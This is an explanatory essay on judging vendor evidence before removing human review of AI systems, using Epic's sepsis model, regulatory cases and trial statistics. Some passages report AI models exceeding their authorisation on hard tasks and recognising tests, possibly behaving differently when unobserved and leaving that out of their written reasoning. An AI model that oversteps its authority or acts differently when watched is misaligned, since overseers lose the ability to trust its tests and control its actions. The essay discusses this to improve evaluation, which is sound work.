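Sepsis, one of these conditions, is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early. More than half of US hospitals use health-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its history shows how much the performance a vendor reports can differ from the performance a customer gets, although the model didn't replace a reviewer.

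Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Among the patients it caught, an alert could have helped only the 183 who had not already received timely antibiotics.

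In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap in accuracy to Epic's reference standard. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on this standard by detecting that a doctor is already worried, and the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. Some of its apparent skill came from doctors, which would have been a particular problem for anyone who hoped to manage with fewer of them.

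Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. In his view, Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. Michigan's result doesn't settle how well the model performs either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first model, so some hospitals got the performance Epic had reported and at least one got performance worse than chance.

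Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients, and this time later testing supported Epic's figure. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 patient visits across four health systems. False alarms were still common. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have got very different results. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

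The choice of sepsis definition still affects the measured performance of the second version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran that version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in one health system, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions was used. All three figures are accurate, but a vendor that chose its definition after seeing them could advertise 0.94.

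### Cases that are missing, familiar or out of date

Leaving out hard cases can make a system look better than it is. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the second version of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because these scores are unreliable. When Wong and colleagues followed this advice in their 2026 study, they excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is about 42% of all of them. The researchers disclose the exclusion and warn hospitals about it, but a vendor could quote only the 60% in a sales brochure. Doctors may well recognise many of the excluded patients on arrival, which is a reason to keep doctors involved in detecting sepsis.

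Sometimes a vendor's test covers different kinds of cases from those the product is sold to handle. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* explains that the company had trained the tool almost exclusively on academic writing but sold it for general use.

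Language models raise a further problem because the enormous amount of text they learn from may include the test questions. Suppose a model has seen 200 of 500 exam questions in training and gets all 200 right, along with 80% of the other 300. It scores 88%, although it can answer only 80% of new questions correctly. The best protection is to write or collect the test cases after training ends. Vendors then need to disclose which tests were made this way. OpenAI did so for its alignment tests in a clarification it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication.

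A buyer also needs to know which version the vendor tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the same model, says customers can delegate tasks with greater confidence in its judgment. The supporting test measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task went beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. But OpenAI ran the earlier model without its production safeguards, so customers who had been using it with those safeguards may see a smaller improvement. After a sale, the vendor may also update the model or the customer may change its instructions, and the old score then no longer describes the system in use.

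### What an average score can hide

A good overall score can come mostly from easy cases. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC of 0.89 covered everyone who came to the hospitals, 68% of whom went home from the emergency department. A patient with sepsis is presumably easier to tell from someone with a minor complaint than from another very sick patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was 0.95 for patients triage staff had rated "less urgent" and 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention.

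Rare errors may not appear in the test. A system that makes a potentially fatal error once in 1,000 prescription renewals has about a 60% chance of getting through a 500-case test without making one. The vendor could then truthfully report no dangerous errors, even though a chain of clinics that renewed a million prescriptions a year could expect about 1,000 of them. Even if the error occurs once during the test, it lowers the average score by only 0.2 percentage points, the same as a harmless mistake.

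How a vendor marks the test matters too. If the output is free text, such as a clinical note, the vendor may use another language model to mark it, because experts are slow and expensive. The marking model may give higher marks to text like its own. Anthropic has tested its Claude models for one form of this bias by telling them that Claude wrote a transcript and checking whether they rated it more highly. *Section 4b*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports measurable favouritism in the older Haiku 4.5, but a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which would matter only in a close comparison.

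This is reassuring about favouritism, but two models with similar training can also share gaps in their knowledge. If both miss an interaction between two drugs, the marking model will pass a dangerous renewal even if it isn't biased towards the model that wrote it. A vendor can check for this by having experts mark a random sample without seeing the model's marks. The sample has to include outputs that the model passed, because that is where errors from a shared gap would be.

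### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can tell when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's reasoning, in its written chain of thought, about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI also cautions in the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

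Suppose a prescription agent makes no unauthorised changes in 500 test cases but recognises 400 of them as tests. Only the other 100 cases are direct evidence of what it does when it believes the patient is real. It may behave just as well in a clinic, since recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in one. The vendor may not know how many tests the agent recognised, because testers usually look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

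This problem doesn't affect simpler statistical models such as Epic's, which can't detect that they are being tested. For language models, a partial solution is to run the system silently on live cases, as Dutta and colleagues did with the sepsis model, because the cases are real. This works better for a system that only gives advice than for an agent that takes actions, because testers have to block or simulate the agent's actions, and the agent might detect this.

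### From matching professionals to dropping review

Suppose the system passes all these checks, and independent experts find that it is wrong in 3% of cases and doctors are wrong in 5%. The company still hasn't shown that review is unnecessary, because it has compared the system with a doctor working alone, not with a doctor who checks the system's output.

If the system's errors (3% of cases) and the doctors' errors (5%) were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.15% of cases. In all the others, at least one would have the right answer, so a doctor who is less accurate than the system could still be very useful as a check. Real reviewers are far less useful than this and may even do net harm. The vendor may therefore be right that the check adds nothing, but separate scores for the system and the doctors aren't enough to establish that.

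### The law on unsupported claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law on deceptive advertising, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim about a product, express or implied, before publishing it. Under the FTC's policy statement (1984), the amount of evidence needed depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. Evidence gathered later doesn't undo the violation, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case. Based on these factors, a claim that clinics can stop checking prescriptions should need much more support than a claim that software saves typing.

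The FTC has applied this requirement to a claim that AI could do a professional's job. DoNotPay sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer", but according to the FTC's complaint, it never tested whether the service worked at the level of a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (January 2025), bars the company from claiming that a service performs "like a professional in the relevant field" without competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must produce that evidence through objective testing, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. DoNotPay must also keep any results and complaints that contradict its claims. The order binds only DoNotPay, but a clinic could reasonably ask any vendor for the same evidence and records, especially the contrary results.

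These rules can benefit clinics and banks as well as consumers. Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that many of the FTC's recent cases about exaggerated AI claims involve sales to other businesses, and that the same standards apply however sophisticated the buyer is.

Texas used its state law on deceptive marketing against Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company's advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading content that the AI generates. The two limits are the same number, so a hospital would need to know what counted as critical or severe to interpret them.

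It would also need to know the rate's denominator. If Pieces counted sentences rather than summaries, and each summary had 20 sentences, up to one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe hallucination. Pieces had generated over 5.4 million summaries, so at that rate more than 1,000 could have contained a severe hallucination.

The state's attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that in the September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate. The settlement did not determine the true rate.

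The case closest to a claim about removing people is the Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), which concerns Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto stated in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. In the first version that ran on Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, they still entered about 70% of orders.

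Presto had also reported that at least 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by workers abroad. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement order required Presto to stop such violations but imposed no fine.

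The 95% reflected the work of the people the AI had supposedly replaced as well as the AI's own performance. Buyers should therefore ask whether anyone, including contractors they never see, corrected the system's outputs before the vendor scored them.

A pending case involves similar allegations. Prosecutors and the SEC accuse Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that its AI completed purchases without human intervention, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. They allege that the actual automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert from June, describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of settling, so the SEC's approach has not yet faced a full challenge in court.

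Other recent developments are less relevant to claims about review. The FTC's settlement with Air AI, for example, mainly concerned promises about earnings, business growth and refunds, as CFO Dive reports. The FTC has also limited its own reach by setting aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, after concluding that the complaint did not describe a violation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance still unsettled.

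A vendor can satisfy all these rules and still have too little evidence to justify dropping human review. In the example, the claim "Our system agreed with doctors in 97% of 500 cases" is true and fully supported by the test. The vendor gets into legal trouble if its advertising also implies that nobody needs to check the system. If a clinic draws that conclusion on its own, advertising law is unlikely to help it.

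### The vendors' reply

Vendors have good answers to some criticisms of their evaluations. They hold the data and know their systems better than an outsider does. An outside tester who didn't know that the first-hour scores from Epic's sepsis model were unreliable might have used them and marked the model down, even though Epic had already told its customers about that limitation.

Outside tests are also slow. Epic released its second model in 2022, and the first large outside validation across several health systems appeared in February 2026. Many language models would be replaced several times in that period, so a buyer who waits for independent evidence may get it only after the product is no longer sold.

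Outside tests can also have the faults they reveal in vendors' work. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Clinicians could see the model's alerts, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, but the share of patients with sepsis didn't rise after the hospitals installed the model, which suggests that the effect was small.

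Vendors can also point out that many professional decisions have never been tested in a comparable way. Few clinics know how often their own doctors approve a repeat prescription they should have refused. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies were doing ordinary work, and nobody would have known their catch rate without the experiment. It is unfair to dismiss an imperfect 500-case study while assuming without any study that the doctors are safe.

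It seems right to hold doctors and the AI system to the same standard by testing them on the same cases with the same marking. But the lack of data on doctors doesn't make the system's data any better. Equal error rates would also hide the fact that a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, while a fault in one version of an AI system can simultaneously affect every clinic that uses it.

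### Decisions that a vendor evaluation can support

A poor result in a vendor's own test is usually enough to reject a system, since the vendor had an incentive to report a good one. A good result can justify a supervised trial, in which doctors still approve each prescription renewal before it takes effect. Starting a trial can require less evidence than ending review, because doctors have a chance to catch each error before it reaches a patient. The evaluation can also help the clinic design the trial, for example in choosing which drugs to start with and which kinds of error to plant in the doctors' queue.

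A clinic needs more than the headline score. The vendor should state which version it tested, how it chose the cases and which it excluded, what it used as the right answer, and who or what marked the results. It should also share the individual errors, because a clinic can learn more from reading 15 of them than from the error rate.

In the example, 97% agreement on 500 cases would be a fair reason to let the system propose renewals for a few low-risk drugs while doctors still approve every one. Before the trial, the clinic could ask independent experts to judge the 15 cases where the system and the doctor disagreed, along with a random sample of the other 485, where both could have been wrong.

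## Study designs and sample sizes for withdrawing review

A clinic whose doctors review every prescription renewal that an AI system proposes will eventually want to know whether they can stop. To answer this, a study must compare outcomes with and without review and test whether those without review are worse by more than a stated amount. The question is the same if the clinic wants doctors to check a sample of renewals instead of none.

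At the same AI error rate, review by doctors can help or do harm, depending on how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they change to wrong ones. The system's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to withdraw review.

### What each study design can show

The cheapest design is retrospective scoring, in which the clinic runs the system on old cases and scores its answers. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) used this design to study cutting review, with records from 181 patients with liver cancer. One AI model made the diagnosis, and another judged whether the patient's file contained enough evidence. The half of cases that ranked highest for evidence would skip review, and 98.9% of the diagnoses in that half were correct.

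That is one error in 91 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true accuracy rates that fit the result) runs from about 94% to 99.8%, so the true accuracy could be below the study's 95% target. When the researchers removed the imaging results from the files, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 84.6%. Accuracy might be closer to that figure at a hospital where scans often arrive late. No doctor reviewed these outputs, so this kind of retrospective scoring cannot show what review would have added.

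In a silent parallel run, the system processes live cases while people decide as before, without seeing its output. This exposes problems that don't show up in old data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC was 0.90 at first but 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these changes, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

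Silent runs are fairly quick, averaging 4.4 months among the hospital projects in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, compared with 10.1 months for small clinical trials. But many measure too little. Of the 75 silent trials in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, far fewer reported checking the system's outputs against the truth about the patient than reported technical scores such as the AUC.

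A silent run compares the AI alone with people alone, so it doesn't measure the catch rate. A clinic whose doctors already review the AI's drafts can learn more by saving each draft before the doctor edits it. Experts then mark the draft and the final version without knowing which is which. They only need to mark the few cases that a doctor changed, because the others can't affect the difference between the two versions. In the earlier example of 10,000 prescriptions, doctors corrected 80 and introduced errors into 29 that had been right. This comparison shows how much review achieves now, but not how patients, pharmacists and doctors would behave if review were withdrawn.

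A before-and-after comparison does cover that period. For example, the clinic could drop review on 1 March and compare the three months before and after that date. But the software, the season and the mix of patients may have changed too. The doctors who reviewed renewals probably also recorded the errors, so recorded errors could fall after March while real errors rise. An independent audit of both periods would solve the recording problem but not the others. According to *Man and machine* (2026), observational studies of AI in the courts typically compare outcomes before and after its introduction, and there has been only one randomised field trial of AI risk scores in judges' decisions.

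Random assignment deals with these differences by letting chance decide which cases get a reviewer. Sweden's MASAI trial, for example, randomly assigned women to AI-supported breast screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

The court trial shows why a study of withdrawing review needs some cases decided without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges setting bail saw a risk score in a random half of cases. The score did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. Following the score alone would probably have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. But no defendants had their bail decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. The score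 is also a simple formula based mostly on criminal history, which makes this weak evidence about current AI.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also faced the selective labels problem, which affects loans too. If a bank refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it cannot count its wrong refusals. Because randomisation made the two groups of defendants alike, the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either rate. A bank that randomly assigned applications to review or no review could probably do the same.

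Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising case by case gives biased results if people come to trust an algorithm too much over time, tire of its alerts, or gradually learn when to rely on it. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes. They propose randomising the decision-makers instead, so that some always have the algorithm, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times.

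Withdrawing review from some cases can change how people review the rest, and trials of AI advice raise a similar problem. If a trial withdraws review from half of a doctor's files, the doctor has twice as long for each remaining file and may catch more errors than a doctor with the full load. The trial would then overstate how well ordinary review works. Assigning whole clinics to review or no review avoids this but requires more cases.

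### Non-inferiority

Suppose a randomised trial finds errors in 2.0% of cases with review and 2.4% without, and the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that review makes no difference, because a small trial can miss even quite large effects. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a comparison of AI agents and human experts at analysing software, states, "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same."

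A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Investigators fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they would still accept, before the study begins. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and dropping review passes only if the whole interval is better than the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, an interval from −0.3 to +0.9 points passes. An interval from −0.5 to +1.3 fails, even though it includes zero. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages changing the margin later, because it is hard to prove that the data didn't influence the change.

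Careless work tends to hide a real benefit in an ordinary trial, but it can make a non-inferiority trial easier to pass because, as EMA warns, it makes the two groups look more alike than they are. A vendor could get a good result from a trial in which tired doctors approved everything in the review group. Investigators can guard against this by planting known errors in that group's queue. If the doctors catch hardly any, the trial has shown only that this particular review was useless.

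Checks by other people can also hide a difference between the groups. Pharmacists might phone the clinic about odd prescriptions, and do so more often for the group without review. Patients in both groups could then be equally safe, but only because pharmacists caught errors that doctors would otherwise have caught. The trial should count the errors pharmacists catch as well as the final harm.

### How many cases a comparison needs

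Min, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions. In slightly different notation, the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*m* − *d*)²

*p* is the error rate with review, *q* is the rate without it, *d* is the true difference *q* − *p*, and *m* is the margin. In the constant (1.96 + 0.842)², the 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly passing to 2.5% if the true worsening is as large as the margin (a one-sided significance level of 2.5%). The 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing if the assumed values of *p* and *q* are correct (80% power).

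If both error rates are 2% and the margin is one percentage point, *n* is 7.85 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 3,080 cases per group. Halving the margin quadruples this to about 12,300. Investigators have to assume a value for *d* in advance, and the required sample size depends heavily on it.

| True error rate without review (2% with review) | Cases per group, margin of 1 point | Cases per group, margin of 0.5 points |
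|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | 1,850 | 5,130 |
| 2% | 3,080 | 12,300 |
| 2.25% | 5,800 | 52,200 |

A study with two groups of 12,300 needs 24,600 cases. A chain of clinics that renews a million prescriptions a year would handle that many in nine days, while a practice that renews 100 each working day would need about a year. An expert also has to establish the right answer in every case, which would take about 2,050 hours at five minutes each.

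Medical trials are usually much smaller. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) covered 114 trials, with a median target of 720 participants, a median cost of £1.77 million and an average length of five years. For a trial of that size, with 360 cases per group and a 2% error rate in both, the smallest margin it could use at 80% power is about three percentage points, so it could pass a change that more than doubled the error rate.

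A margin of one percentage point may be too wide. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, doctors' review lowers a clinic's error rate by half a point, from 2% to about 1.5%. A trial with 12,300 cases per group and a one-point margin would support removing review more than 80% of the time, even though review prevents a quarter of the errors. For non-inferiority trials meant to show that a new drug works at all, EMA guards against this problem by requiring a margin no larger than a cautious estimate of the old drug's whole effect. The clinic should likewise measure how much review reduces errors before it sets the margin.

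### The rule of three

A trial of this kind may be no use for rare but grave errors, because neither group may contain any. Investigators can still calculate how high the true failure rate could be when they observe no failures. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. Above about 30 cases, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

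If a system makes no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or 12,000 a year at the chain that renews a million prescriptions a year. After 1,250 renewals with no dangerous errors, the upper bound falls to 0.24%, or 2,400 a year. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such renewals.

A system that only just meets the limit, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. For an 80% chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about 1 in 134,000. A single failure doesn't prove that the system is too dangerous, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the clinic would then need about 47,000 cases.

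The rule also assumes that any failure would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the doctors who check the 250 renewals notice only 40% of dangerous errors, finding none gives an upper bound of 3% instead of 1.2%.

### Why the real number is usually larger

These calculations treat cases as independent, but an AI system's errors often cluster. One clinic may see many similar patients or enter its data in an unusual way. When investigators randomise whole clinics, they multiply the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of cases per clinic and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a clinic are. With 100 cases per clinic and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the required sample rises from 3,080 cases per group to about 6,100. A larger sample still can't reveal a fault that affects only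 cases it leaves out. For example, 30,000 renewals of other products will not show that the system always misreads one manufacturer's label.

Small groups of patients need enough cases of their own because the rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If the 1,250 clean renewals were spread evenly over ten classes of drug, each class would have 125 cases and a bound of 2.4%. A clinic that wants to drop review for blood thinners should use the 2.4% bound, not the overall 0.24%.

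People may also manipulate the system. Someone who wants sedatives could try different answers until it approves the request, then tell others what worked. They have more reason to try once no doctor reads the requests. Even if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 among ordinary patients, it could be much higher for such a person. Testers have to attack the system deliberately to estimate that rate, and a determined user may still think of an attack they didn't try.

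A clean record applies only to the model version that produced it. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, a practice with 100 renewals per working day sees about 6,500 cases per version. Even with no failures, that is enough to bound the failure rate at roughly 1 in 2,200, but not at 1 in 10,000. Practices that use the same version can pool their cases, although pooled figures may hide poor results at one of them. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes research on schizophrenia treatment in which a prediction model did well in the hospital where it was trained but was close to random in another.

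### Who sets the margin

A margin of one percentage point allows up to 10,000 additional wrong prescriptions per million renewals. A statistician can calculate how many cases are needed to test that margin, but whether saving doctors' time justifies that many errors is a value judgment. The vendor and the clinic would save money if review ended, while patients would bear the risk of taking the wrong medication.

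Drug regulators acknowledge that choosing the margin requires judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quoted by Totton and colleagues, defines the clinical margin as "the largest loss of effect that would be clinically acceptable". EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to an early draft of the FDA's guidance partly because EFSPI considered this choice "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". Experts also disagree about what the margin means. *Superiority and non-inferiority* equates it with the smallest difference that matters to clinicians and patients, whereas EMA expects it to be smaller than that.

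Investigators don't always explain their choice of margin. Of the 114 British trials, 62 justified it, and 24 gave no reason in documents where one should have appeared. Thirty drew on clinicians' judgment and 20 on patients' judgment.

EMA's draft covers medicines and does not bind a clinic that wants to end review, but two of its rules would be useful there. Investigators should not choose a margin merely because they can afford a trial large enough to meet it, and they may not widen it because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages, such as convenience. Under the second rule, the clinic would have to show in the study how much time doctors save, then weigh that against any extra errors. Whoever sets the margin should also publish how many extra errors it allows per year, because patients can judge that more easily than a percentage.

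### Choosing a yardstick

Besides setting the margin for how much worse the system may perform, investigators have to decide what to compare it with. Current practice is the obvious choice because it is easy to measure and matches the decision the clinic faces, but if the clinic's review is poor, a poor system could pass. And if each new version may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, the error rate could rise from 2% to 5% in three steps without any version failing. Comparing every version with the original reviewed process would prevent this.

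Another possible benchmark is what competent professionals would achieve with enough time. A bank could then not use its own understaffing as an argument for withdrawing review. This benchmark is fairer to applicants but harder to apply, because someone has to decide who counts as competent and how much time is enough, then test those people on the same cases. In that test, the professionals should check the AI's output rather than work alone.

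An absolute limit, such as no more than one dangerous error in 10,000 renewals, does not depend on how well human reviewers perform, which makes it attractive when errors could cause grave harm. But it can rule out a system that would be safer than the current process. If reviewed renewals contain a dangerous error once in 2,000 cases and the AI alone would make one in 5,000, the limit rejects a change that would prevent 60% of dangerous errors.

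Investigators can combine these yardsticks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) did so for a plan to have tenders reviewed by a human and an AI instead of two humans. The AI and the human were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, which was no worse than the usual variation between two people and below the preset limit of 5%. The study concluded that the AI could safely replace part of the human review. However, it measured consistency, which does not reveal mistakes that both reviewers make. For prescriptions, it seems sensible to compare the AI's ordinary errors with those of competent review and to set an absolute limit on dangerous errors, unless current practice already exceeds that limit and the AI is clearly safer.

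### Whether such demands block useful systems

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical prediction models. A trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. They recommend that hospitals monitor these systems continuously and use more flexible trials. Waiting for evidence can also do harm, because if review introduces more errors than it corrects, the extra errors continue until review is withdrawn.

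American regulators have not generally required trials for AI devices. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 authorised devices had links to registered prospective trials. A stricter rule might have kept many useful products from reaching hospitals. But under the current approach, a hospital that wants to drop review will seldom find a trial to rely on.

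The objection is strong against requiring one enormous trial before anything changes, but much weaker against increasing exposure in stages, as Utah's trial of prescription renewals does. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out such stages for AI that helps choose heart drugs: tests on old data, a silent run, a randomised trial, and then surveillance in use.

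The rule of three suggests how quickly to withdraw review. After *n* clean cases, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the next *n* cases should produce no more than about three failures on average. A clinic with 1,250 clean reviewed cases could let the next 1,250 go without prior review, then 2,500, then 5,000, reaching a total of 40,000 cases after five doublings. The plausible harm would be roughly the same at each stage. Experts would have to check the unreviewed cases afterwards to find out whether they were clean. The system should return to an earlier stage after a substantial update.

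The clinic can also start with the cases it understands best. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) proposes this for donated kidneys, using a rule to select the organs with enough evidence for automation to be an option.

The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm an error can do. For software that sorts incoming letters, a before-and-after comparison with an audit is probably enough. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused loan, so it could reasonably withdraw review from a random share of applications while it collects evidence, if applicants can easily appeal. For a drug that kills at the wrong dose, even three failures are too many, and most clinics will never have enough cases to rule them out. When a trial cannot feasibly be large enough, EMA advises admitting that it cannot show what it set out to show. A clinic in that position can pool its cases with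 other clinics that use the same version, or keep the doctor's review.

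## Medical trials in which AI replaced a human reading

In medical imaging, a few AI systems already do work that used to need a human reader. Four examples are IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease; the AI-supported breast screening in Sweden's MASAI trial; DERM, which assesses suspicious skin lesions in Britain's National Health Service (NHS); and ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays. Only IDx-DR and MASAI have well-known results against a pass mark that investigators set in advance. None of the four is supported by a trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI alone or to the same AI with a reviewer.

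### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions can escape medical-device regulation, but only if a clinician stays involved. Congress created this exemption in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies it. Software has to meet four criteria:

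1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and its maker does not intend it to replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

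Software that reads images fails the first criterion, so IDx-DR would be a device even if an ophthalmologist checked every result. The clinician's role matters more for software that works from text and test results. A system that gives a doctor a ranked list of drugs, with the reasons for each, could be exempt. A system that issues the prescription itself does not meet the third and fourth criteria, and its maker would normally need FDA authorisation. Software that advises patients directly is also outside the exemption.

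FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, connect this to automation bias, which they say increases when people have to act quickly. They give software that raises an alarm for sepsis as one example of a device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not said when a decision becomes "time critical".

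The 2026 guidance also loosens the rules for software that gives a single recommendation rather than a list of options. FDA used to treat such software as a device. It still thinks the software fails the third criterion, but it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA's commissioner said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency took the unusual step of making them without asking for public comment.

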